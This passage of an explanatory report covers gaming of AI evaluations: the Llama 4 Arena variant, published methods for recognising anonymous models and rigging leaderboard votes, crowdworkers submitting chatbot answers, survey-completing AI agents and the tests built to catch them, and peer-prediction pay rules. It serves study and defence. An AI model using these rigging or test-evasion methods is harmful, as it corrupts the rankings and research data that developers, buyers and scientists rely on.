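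### The Llama 4 model that nobody could download

After Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, users asked about its result on the leaderboard. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena explained that the ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not the version that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to revise the rules.

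This problem is different from getting a high rating by luck after many tries. The experimental model's rating may have been accurate, and another 100,000 votes might have confirmed it, but it was the rating of a different product. A buyer who chose the downloadable Maverick because of that rating would have been misled no matter how carefully the site had counted the votes.

A developer that wants Arena to rate a model before its general release must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can be retested. Arena also requires continued access to every ranked model for at least 30 days. These rules make a repeat of the Llama case much riskier for a developer, but they depend on somebody noticing a difference. Outsiders can run an open-weight model themselves and compare its answers, but when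 a company serves a model only from its own computers, nobody outside the company can see which version is answering.

### Recognising an anonymous model

Voters could also manipulate the ratings directly. To promote a model, a voter has to know which answer came from it, and the site hides the models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by a team from Google and four universities, shows that hiding the names gives little protection.

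The simplest trick is to ask "Who are you?", which identified the model's family more than 90% of the time for all seven models in one test. Chatbot Arena already discarded votes from conversations in which a model revealed its name. The team therefore built a detector that relies on style:

1. Choose a question and put it to the target model 50 times through its ordinary public service.
2. Collect 50 answers to the same question from other models.
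3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by how often each word appears.

With well-chosen questions, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models. Questions in mathematics or in languages other than English worked especially well. Answer length alone gave a correct guess about 70% of the time. A company promoting its own model could identify it even more easily by recording every answer the model gave and looking for a match. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) extends the concern to leaderboards for image generators.

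### How many votes move a rank

The Google-led team then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker votes for the target whenever the detector recognises it and otherwise abstains. An "interaction" in the table is any battle the attacker starts, including those that end without a vote:

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
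| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker must go through many battles to cast a few votes, because the site has more than a hundred models and the target rarely appears. A newly launched model is easier to promote because the site may show it far more often. If it appeared in a fifth of battles, casting 696 votes would take about 3,500 interactions. Singh and colleagues add that the operators told developers when testing of their models began and which code names were used, which could also help an attacker.

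Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can also raise a target model's ranking by voting in battles that don't include it. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can affect the target's ranking. Suppose the target is just behind a rival that has often beaten model X. When X meets model Y, the attacker votes for Y. This lowers X's rating, so the rival's past wins over X count for less and the rival's rating falls.

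In an idealised simulation with 20,000 manipulated votes, this method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only when the target appeared. It raised the target five or six places even when the target never appeared in a battle. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred such votes can improve a model's rank.

Very close ratings make this possible. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes from an older set of 57,477 was enough to put a different model in first place. Both models were versions of GPT-4, and they were practically tied. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but the result shows that first place on a leaderboard sometimes depends on very few of them.

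None of these researchers tampered with the real leaderboard, and its operators told the Google-led team that they knew of no attempt to manipulate it. Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena has therefore been shown to be possible, but no case has been documented. A successful attacker would look much like an ordinary voter, so manipulation could have gone unnoticed.

### Defences against false votes

Building the detector cost the Google-led team $440, and without defences the attacker would have few other expenses. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote. After the team reported the problem in August 2024, the operators worked on adding logins and more tests for automated users. Logins add to the attacker's expenses by requiring many accounts, but they may also discourage honest visitors.

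Refusing to count repeated questions should make the attack more expensive, because the attacker needs a new detector for each question, which the team estimated would cost about $2.20. Moving from second place to first would then cost about $99,000 for 45,000 interactions, which a large company could easily afford. Min and colleagues weaken the defence further with a classifier that recognised models from answers to questions it had never seen. In a small test on the live site with three models, it correctly identified which model wrote 161 of 180 such answers.

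Another approach is to look for unusual voting patterns. Somebody who always favours one model and votes at random in every other battle soon stands out. An attacker can avoid this by following the public ranking in those other battles. The Google-led team's answer was to publish slightly altered ratings, which expose an attacker who copies them but make the leaderboard less accurate for everybody else. Min and colleagues found that an attacker could also cut the detection rate to 20% by casting about 20% of votes normally, which reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%.

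They also tested a filter that discarded a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning based on past votes. The attack still raised its target model by more than six places. A stricter filter would remove more false votes, but also more honest upsets, including the first signs that the site had rated a model wrongly.

### Ownership and rules in 2026

The research project is now a company. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. Its annualised revenue grew from $30 million to more than $100 million over roughly the same period. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes the revenue to paid evaluations. Arena has sold these to businesses and model developers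 since September 2025, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but some of the companies it ranks are now potential customers. This gives Arena a reason to avoid upsetting large developers and makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't show that money affects the ratings. In mid-2025 LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena offers the rating software and "a fraction of the data".

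Developers may still test several private variants and withdraw the ones they don't want, but they can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. After private testing drew criticism in 2025, the operators said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would label the model's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. The present rule covers any model that Arena tested before release, even if it was the only variant. Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't say how many that is. This is a sensible remedy for lucky scores, since the fresh votes played no part in selecting the variant. But the rules don't require Arena to publish how many variants a developer tried, although this was one of the main demands in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

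Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy for the practice of releasing several nearly identical models in the hope that one gets lucky. Each developer would have to rank its own models. Suppose it enters the same model twice and ranks copy A above copy B, but the votes put A at 1300 and B at 1310. The site would then give both copies the lower rating, 1300, so the developer could benefit only by knowing in advance which copy would be lucky. They prove that any remaining advantage shrinks as the number of votes grows. They designed the system for public models, so to use it for private variants, Arena would have to collect the developer's ranking before showing the developer any results.

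## Data-labelling platforms: workers who submit a machine's answers

Unlike Chatbot Arena's voters, who are unpaid, workers on data-labelling platforms usually earn a few cents for each judgement. A worker who has a chatbot make the judgements can earn more or work less. The buyer then pays for judgements it could have got directly from the chatbot, and may not notice.

For two decades the best-known of these platforms was Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, which opened in 2005. Customers, called requesters, posted small jobs such as labelling photographs, transcribing audio or answering surveys. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) gives Amazon's figure of more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, which may be well out of date. Requesters didn't pay until they accepted the work, but according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer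 available* (2026), MTurk approved it automatically if they took no action for 30 days. Requesters who never checked the work therefore paid for all of it.

### How requesters check the work

One check is to mix in gold questions, tasks whose answers the requester already knows. Suppose a worker sorts 100 photographs into two classes. Ten of the photographs are gold questions, and the requester pays only if the worker gets at least eight of those ten right. A worker who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time. A careful worker who gets 95% of photographs right passes 99% of the time, and so does a chatbot with the same accuracy.

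Requesters can also give each photograph to three workers and take the majority label. As with a panel of model judges, this helps only if the workers' mistakes differ. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three paste the same answers from a chatbot that is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Their agreement also makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

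Other checks concern the worker. MTurk recorded the share of each person's past work that requesters had approved, and researchers often admit only people with a rating above, say, 98%. Many also discard responses that arrive implausibly fast. Surveys add attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" that anybody reading the question would follow. Surveys need these checks because an opinion has no correct answer to compare it with. Peer prediction tries to solve the same problem.

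### Bots and careless answers before chatbots

Before chatbots, a worker could save effort by clicking at random or running a script that filled in the form. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, a rival platform aimed at academics, told Retraction Watch that such scripts have existed since the early days of online surveys and are easy to identify because their answers are rubbish (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026).

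Bored people also give rubbish answers, so it is hard to tell how many bots there were. The researchers Webb and Tangney examined raw MTurk data and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* cites studies from 2018 to 2023 that attribute such answers to careless people instead. Sulik, a critic quoted there, compares using raw MTurk data to drinking river water just below a sewage outlet.

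*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that the recommended check was to ask people to justify an answer in their own words, because neither scripts nor careless respondents wrote sensible prose. That worked until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when open questions became the easiest ones to have a machine answer.

### Two experiments in the summer of 2023

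About six months later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense medical paper abstracts to about 100 words, which they expected to take about four minutes. The task came from an earlier experiment on how information gets lost when people retell it, for which even a good machine summary would be useless. Forty-four workers produced 46 distinct summaries.

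GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries, 128 summaries that people had written for the earlier experiment, and the 16 original abstracts. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the examples held back from training.

The estimate that 33 to 46% of workers used a language model comes from two settings of this classifier. It flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) when the threshold was a probability above 50% that a machine wrote the text, and 15 (33%) when the threshold was 98%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 31 to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20 to 45% for the lower.

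The web page also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is weak evidence that it rarely mislabels human writing, because a classifier that mislabelled 45% of human-written summaries would still get five in a row right one time in twenty. Many workers pasted passages from the abstract they were summarising, so pasting alone is weak evidence of machine use. Stronger evidence comes from 13 pasted summaries that reused very little of the abstract's wording. The classifier, which did not use the pasting data, flagged ten of them as machine-written.

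The team repeated the task on Prolific that July, with two of the platform's staff as co-authors. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, first gave it to 168 workers without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third used it. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% of those from workers who hadn't. The researchers then divided another 720 workers at random into nine groups, to test whether requests and obstacles would help. The table gives the estimated share of summaries written with a language model:

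| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle nearly halved the estimate. Each figure is uncertain by roughly four to seven points either way, so small differences between groups mean little.

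Admissions fell much more than estimated use. Among workers who faced no obstacle, the direct request cut the share who admitted using ChatGPT from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request may have persuaded more people to deny using AI than to stop. The researchers also had stronger evidence against 31 workers, such as an impossibly fast finish or stray text pasted from ChatGPT's website, and only 11 of them admitted using it.

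Some buyers would have preferred the summaries flagged as synthetic, which kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the rest. But the flagged summaries were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27%. This uniformity harms research into how people differ and may harm models trained on the text. Preventing AI use also had a drawback. Among the summaries judged human, those from workers who had been told not to use AI kept fewer keywords than the others.

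Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all of workers' use of language models as cheating. A company that only wanted accurate summaries loses the money it could have saved by asking the model itself, while researchers running the experiment on human retelling lose the human-written text they needed as data.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly used surveys, where people are less tempted to use AI than when summarising a medical paper, so a lower figure doesn't show that AI use has declined. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. In their basic survey, they flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%). All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating was almost useless as a check on MTurk.

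Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who used AI. They flagged participants who admitted using it, who pasted something for every open question, or who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", which pop up when a user selects text on ChatGPT's website, and deleted them before submitting. The rule could wrongly flag someone who wrote their own answers in a separate program and pasted them in, and it would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answers.

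Timing did not reliably distinguish the flagged participants from the others. They took a median of ten minutes, against six for the others, but that difference could be chance. A question about whom they would like to have dinner with was more informative. Of the 46 people flagged across the main surveys, 16 chose a scientist (six chose Alan Turing), compared with one of the 153 others. But 41 of the 46 were on MTurk and nearly all the others were on Prolific, so this may partly reflect a difference between the platforms.

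When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group of MTurk workers, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 84%, because the ban had removed their main means of detection. About 29% of responses were now junk, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies, and one participant in seven sent no keystroke records, probably after tampering with the page's code.

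Two other Prolific studies show how much the measured rate depends on the definition. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people between May and July 2025. It compared each suspicious answer with that person's keystrokes and concluded that about 9% of people had pasted or outsourced answers despite measures to deter them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is at best an upper limit on AI use, because people copy text for many reasons.

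The 9% who cheated outscored honest participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Simulations suggest that undetected cheating at this level can shrink the effects a study observes by 10% and increase the sample size it needs by up to 30%.

### Respondents that are not people at all

A worker who pastes in a model's answers still has to open the survey and click through it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that completes surveys without a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per response, which leaves a large profit on a survey that pays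 a dollar.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that, besides passing the checks inside a survey, an agent on a real platform needs an account that survives identity checks and builds up a believable history, which Westwood didn't test. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their reply, but the distinction is sound, because an agent's ability to complete a survey isn't evidence that agents are completing many.

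Gordon's team at Prolific tried to count the AI agents among 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, 2026). Their detector flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor, but chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures, so most of the flagged respondents were probably conventional scripts rather than chatbots. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outside researchers examine its detector.

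Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published tests for detecting AI agents that answer surveys. They began with 12 tests, including hidden instructions that only a machine would read and measurements of typing rhythm, and kept five that commercial agents often failed and people rarely did. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, where the researchers could see them, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Every commercial agent working from simple instructions also failed at least one. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk.

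The recent figures for MTurk differ so widely because they count different things:

| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or an admission | 84% | 8% on Prolific |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Suspected automated respondents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 41% | 6% on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics |

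Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to beat their tests. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey failed every time. A seventh designer, who knew all five tests and could practise against them, built an agent that evaded the four it tried to beat. The designer left out the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because evading it would have broken browser terms. But the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. The tests protected against paid cheating because beating them lost money, and that protection will weaken if agents get cheaper. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

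Ordinary browser agents are easier to catch, at least when their users don't configure them carefully. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three of them to complete the drone survey. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Perplexity's agent finished 28 surveys and reported using AI in 27 of them. Telling the agents to avoid detection mostly made them finish fewer surveys.

Prolific now requires account holders to pass unannounced video checks and suspends those who fail. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company introduced automatic bot checks in February 2026 and pays researchers back twice the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent. The refund policy gives Prolific a reason to look for agents but also to avoid finding too many.

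### Spam at Scale AI

AI companies buy much of their training material from contractors such as Scale AI, which recruits workers through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. In 2025 Sam Blum of *Inc.* reported on internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that helped to train Google's AI. According to Futurism's summary of the investigation, the programme was supposed to employ experts in their fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, unqualified contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and Scale often paid them anyway.

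Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything (statement reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). Workers could still have submitted a great deal of spam, and how much of it reached Google is not public. OpenAI's decision to stop buying from Scale that June is poor evidence about quality, because Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that it came days after Meta invested in Scale, and that OpenAI had already been reducing the work.

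Contributors also get past the entry requirements by buying someone else's account. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found supposedly verified accounts for sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. Internal documents showed that Scale had struggled for years with duplicate accounts and with people hiding their location, and that it had tried to reduce cheating by barring users in some countries from projects. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts. Barring whole countries probably adds to the demand, since a competent worker in a barred country can get the job only under a false name. When an account has been sold, its earlier good record is not evidence about the person now using it.

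### Low pay, rejected work and wrongful bans

Workers also complain of being cheated, mostly by requesters and platforms. Krystal Kauffman relied on MTurk for a living after an illness in 2015 and later became an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes generally low pay, mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. MTurk could also ban people for sharing an internet address, even within one household. Xu and Malkin found closely related addresses among 41% of their basic MTurk sample and treated them as a possible sign of coordination. Such addresses can be a useful warning, but they are a bad reason to ban somebody automatically.

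Scale's workers make similar complaints. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (2025) reports accusations of wage theft against the company. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, contractors describe falling pay and long, unpaid training sessions required to join a project.

Better detection can make wrongful rejections a larger share of all rejections. Suppose the five tests of Zhang and colleagues catch every AI agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people on both MTurk and Prolific. About one in 28 flagged responses would then come from an honest person on MTurk, where 41% failed, compared with nearly four in ten on Prolific, where 6% failed. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns researchers against adding their own typing-speed checks, because these wrongly flag fast typists and people working from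 notes. Each rejection on Prolific reduces a worker's access to later studies.

Arbitrary rejection weakens the incentive to work honestly. If a task pays 10 cents and takes a minute to do properly, a careful worker earns $6 an hour. If requesters reject a fifth of all work at random, that falls to $4.80, and being careful doesn't improve a worker's chance of being paid. A worker who pastes a chatbot's answer in 15 seconds still makes $19.20 an hour. Doubling the piece rate would double both incomes and leave pasting four times as profitable as careful work, unless workers had more to lose when caught.

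It is uncertain how much poor conditions cause AI use. Xu and Malkin, like Veselovsky's team, aimed to pay about $15 an hour on MTurk and still found heavy use there, so low pay for the task at hand can't be the whole explanation. Workers may carry over habits from worse-paid jobs. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial on this question with about 3,000 Prolific workers, and it runs until the end of December 2026.

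### Mechanical Turk closes

Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the platform permanently on 30 September. Kauffman reports that most workers she met learned of the closure from one another in late August, about a month before they lost the income.

Amazon did not give machine-written answers as a reason for the shutdown. Its notice said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment", and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) confirms that the company gave no more specific reason. Both TechRepublic and The Next Web cited the finding that up to 46% of workers used AI, the upper estimate from those 46 summaries in 2023. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, instead attributed the decline to Amazon putting less money into the platform while competitors drew workers away. Unreliable answers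 may also have driven customers away, but nobody outside Amazon knows how much that mattered.

Some travel and insurance companies were still using MTurk for data work and had to find another supplier. Requesters had until 30 October to review the last finished tasks before automatic approval took effect.

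## Checking work when the right answer is unknown

Suppose a company has thousands of customer-support conversations and pays workers to mark each one "solved" or "unsolved". Reading a conversation properly takes eight minutes, so a worker who values her time at $15 an hour saves $2 worth of time by pasting in a chatbot's answer instead. The company doesn't know the right answers, which is why it is buying labels. It could have an expert re-read a random sample and fine workers for mistakes. Without an expert, it could pay workers according to how their answers compare with one another's, an approach called peer prediction.

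### How large a fine has to be

Suppose the expert audits a share *p* of the conversations and skipping the work saves *g*. If skipped work always fails an audit, the fine deters a worker only when

fine > g / p

With *g* at $2 and *p* at 5%, that is $40. But a chatbot's answer is often right. If it passes an audit with probability *q*, the condition becomes

fine > g / (p(1 − q))

With *q* at 95%, the fine rises from $40 to $800. Over 100 conversations, pasting saves the worker $200, while the expert checks five of her answers and finds an average of 0.25 mistakes.

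Both formulas assume that careful work always passes. If it passes with probability *h*, the fine must exceed g / (p(h − q)). This follows from a more general condition for random checks derived in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). If a careful worker passes 98% of audits, the fine must exceed $1,333, and her honest mistakes would cost her an average of $1.33 per conversation. If the chatbot is more accurate than the worker, no fine is large enough, because honest workers would pay it more often than cheats would.

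Labelling platforms can't easily collect $800 from a worker, which at $2.50 per conversation is the pay for 320 conversations, or about 43 hours of reading. A platform could demand a deposit, but many workers couldn't afford one, and those who could would have to trust the platform not to reject good work. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) suggests deposits or the threat of exclusion for people who would otherwise refuse to accept a loss. But exclusion does little to deter a worker who can buy another account. Systems that pay in points can impose losses more easily, because they can deduct points without anybody's consent.

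More auditing doesn't solve the problem either. If the expert checked every conversation, the fine would still have to exceed $40, and the company would be paying an expert to label everything. Replacing the fine with a bonus for passing an audit would mean the company didn't have to collect money from anyone, but an $800 bonus on 5% of conversations would cost an average of $40 per conversation to prevent cheating that saves $2.

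### Paying for a good prediction

Miller and colleagues wanted honest product ratings when no objective result would ever arrive. Paying people for agreeing, the obvious rule, can reward lying. In their example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the site pays her for matching the next rating, she does best to report a good experience.

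Their solution turns each rating into a forecast of the next one. A "good" rating becomes a forecast that the next rating has a 71% chance of being good, while a "bad" rating lowers that chance to 54%. The site then scores the buyer by the natural logarithm of the probability her forecast gave to the next buyer's actual rating. After a bad experience, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. Each buyer therefore does best by being honest, provided she expects the next buyer to be honest too. The site can add a constant to the scores to make the payments positive.

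But buyers can also expect each other to be lazy. If everyone always reports "good", each scores −0.34, which is higher than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. The site also has to know the probabilities, though it may be able to estimate them from past ratings. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing them in advance. The site can ask participants for information about how their answers are related, or give each participant many similar tasks. Using many tasks can also stop the site from rewarding people who always give the same answer.

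### Subtracting agreement on different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed paying workers only for agreement beyond what their general habits would produce. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, simplified and extended the rule. For two workers, it works like this:

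1. Both workers label conversation A. One also labels conversation B, and the other also labels conversation C.
2. Each earns a point if their answers on A match.
3. Each loses a point if the first worker's answer on B matches the second worker's answer on C.

The workers don't know which conversations will earn points and which will lose them.

Suppose 60% of the conversations were solved and honest workers judge 80% correctly. They agree about the same conversation when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each answers "solved" 56% of the time, so they agree about different conversations with a probability of 0.56² + 0.44², or about 0.51. Their average pay is the difference, 0.17 points. The table compares this with other strategies:

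| What the two workers do | Agreement on the same conversation | Agreement on different conversations | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Both always answer "solved" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One works honestly, one pastes from a 90%-accurate model | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Both paste the same 90%-accurate model's answers | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Both answer "solved" if the conversation's number is odd | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

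The rule works as intended when workers either read the conversations or give a blanket answer. To cover the $2 cost of careful reading, the company must pay about $11.57 per point. At that rate, two workers who paste the same model's answers earn $5.64 per conversation without reading anything. The last row is worse, because the workers earn slightly more for useless labels.

Honest workers can also lose a point on a conversation through bad luck. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment so that nobody owes money, but here that would add $11.57 to the price of each label. Settling accounts after about 100 conversations would be cheaper, since an honest worker's total would rarely be negative by then.

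With more than two possible answers, simple matching can reward misreporting. If one essay grader often sees a 1 where another sees a 2, both can earn more by reporting 1 whenever they see either grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 104 grading questions from online courses and found that the condition simple matching needs to work held for about a third of questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their solution, the correlated agreement rule, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Grades of 1 and 2 can then count as agreement, so graders don't need to report 1 for both.

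### Unplanned collusion

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their rule, workers earn at least as much when everybody makes an honest effort as they do under any other stable pattern of behaviour. Shnayder and colleagues prove a similar result for the correlated agreement rule. Both proofs assume that the tasks are statistically alike and independent, that workers want to maximise their average pay, and that a worker who makes no effort learns nothing useful about a task. Chatbots break the last assumption, because they give a lazy worker an informative answer that other lazy workers can get too.

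Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by keeping workers from learning who else has labelled the same task. But workers who paste from the same model produce matching answers without communicating, which has the same effect on their pay as collusion. They may not know that the payment rule rewards agreement, and each may only be trying to save time.

Pasting a model's answers can earn more than honest work even if the model is no better than the workers. Suppose the model is right only 70% of the time. A worker who pastes its answers while everyone else is honest earns 0.12 points, less than the 0.17 for honest work, but two workers who paste the same answers earn about 0.50 each. Pasting therefore earns more once about 13% of the other workers do it, even before counting the time saved. Veselovsky's estimates of AI use in summarising were all above that level.

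Miller and colleagues suggest making collusion harder by choosing each person's partner at random after all the reports are in. This would break up a deal between two friends, but any two workers with the same pasted answers would still match. They also show how to fund each person's payments from the other participants, so that all payments sum to zero. Participants then can't all profit from collusion, but those who paste can still profit at the expense of those who don't.

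### When audits work better alone

Gao and colleagues raised this problem before chatbots were a concern. Students marking an essay, for example, can judge it by its length or grammar without following the argument. A payment rule based only on their marks can't distinguish between these approaches. If an easy-to-check clue produces the same statistical pattern of agreement as careful reading, the rule must pay the same for both, so participants are better off using the clue and saving the effort. This result covers any rule that uses only participants' reports, without prior information about how honest answers should be distributed.

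They also found that adding peer prediction to random audits can increase the number of audits needed. In the labelling example, suppose the company pays for audited conversations by the same rule and rate as before, but compares the worker's answers with those of an expert who is always right. Honest workers average $3.33 per audited conversation, while workers who answer by odd and even numbers average nothing. If unaudited conversations earn a flat fee, honest work covers its $2 cost once the company audits 60% of them. If unaudited conversations earn peer-prediction payments, the company has to audit 81% before a group of honest workers earns more, after costs, than a group answering by odd and even numbers.

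Peer prediction needs more audits than a flat fee because it rewards workers for doing what the others do. When everyone else uses odd and even numbers, a worker who starts reading loses her matching points as well as her time, and audits have to make up for both. A flat fee doesn't depend on the others, so audits only have to make up for the effort of reading. Gao and colleagues prove that this disadvantage applies to every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of, under conditions they consider natural. If the company could afford larger audit rewards, it would need fewer audits under either arrangement.

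Shnayder and colleagues accept that clues requiring little effort are a "seemingly pervasive problem", but reply that workers have no reason to use them if careful work produces a stronger pattern of agreement. That may protect tasks where careful workers nearly always agree, but two imperfect readers will seldom agree as often as two workers who submit the same chatbot's answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh object instead to random checking, which they say wastes too much effort at the scale needed to motivate workers. The $800 fine partly supports this, but wasteful checking is no reason to trust peer prediction when workers can easily submit matching answers without doing the work.

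### Discounting what a chatbot would have answered

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) try to repair peer prediction by ignoring agreement that a chatbot could have produced. The company first has a chatbot mark each conversation "solved" or "unsolved", then applies the multi-task rule separately within each group.

Workers who paste exactly those chatbot answers earn nothing, because their answers within a pile match whether they label the same conversation or different ones. Honest workers still agree more often on the same conversation than on different ones, because they may both notice when the chatbot is wrong. In the example with a 90%-accurate chatbot, honest workers would average about 0.06 points if their mistakes were unrelated to the chatbot's. Honest work again pays more than pasting, but the company has to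 pay nearly three times as much per point to compensate workers for reading.

The researchers tested this on people's labels for toxic comments and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced up to a fifth of the workers with simulated cheats who gave GPT-4's answers, and added others who answered at random or usually gave the most common label. On the chatbot comparisons, the new rule separated honest workers from cheats with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the correlated agreement rule. The older rule scored 0.43 or less in a tenth of the simulated crowds, which is worse than guessing, while the corresponding figure for the new rule was 0.77. The improvement was much smaller for the toxicity labels, from 0.89 to 0.91.

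The repair works best when the company samples the same model that the workers use. When the researchers used a different model for each, the cheats' answers were often still clearly related to the human labels. A worker can exploit this by switching to a model the company hasn't sampled. The guarantee that held up in the tests also covers only simple cheating, such as pasting or guessing on some tasks. It doesn't cover a worker who reads a conversation and combines her own judgement with the chatbot's to raise her score.

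### Experiments with people

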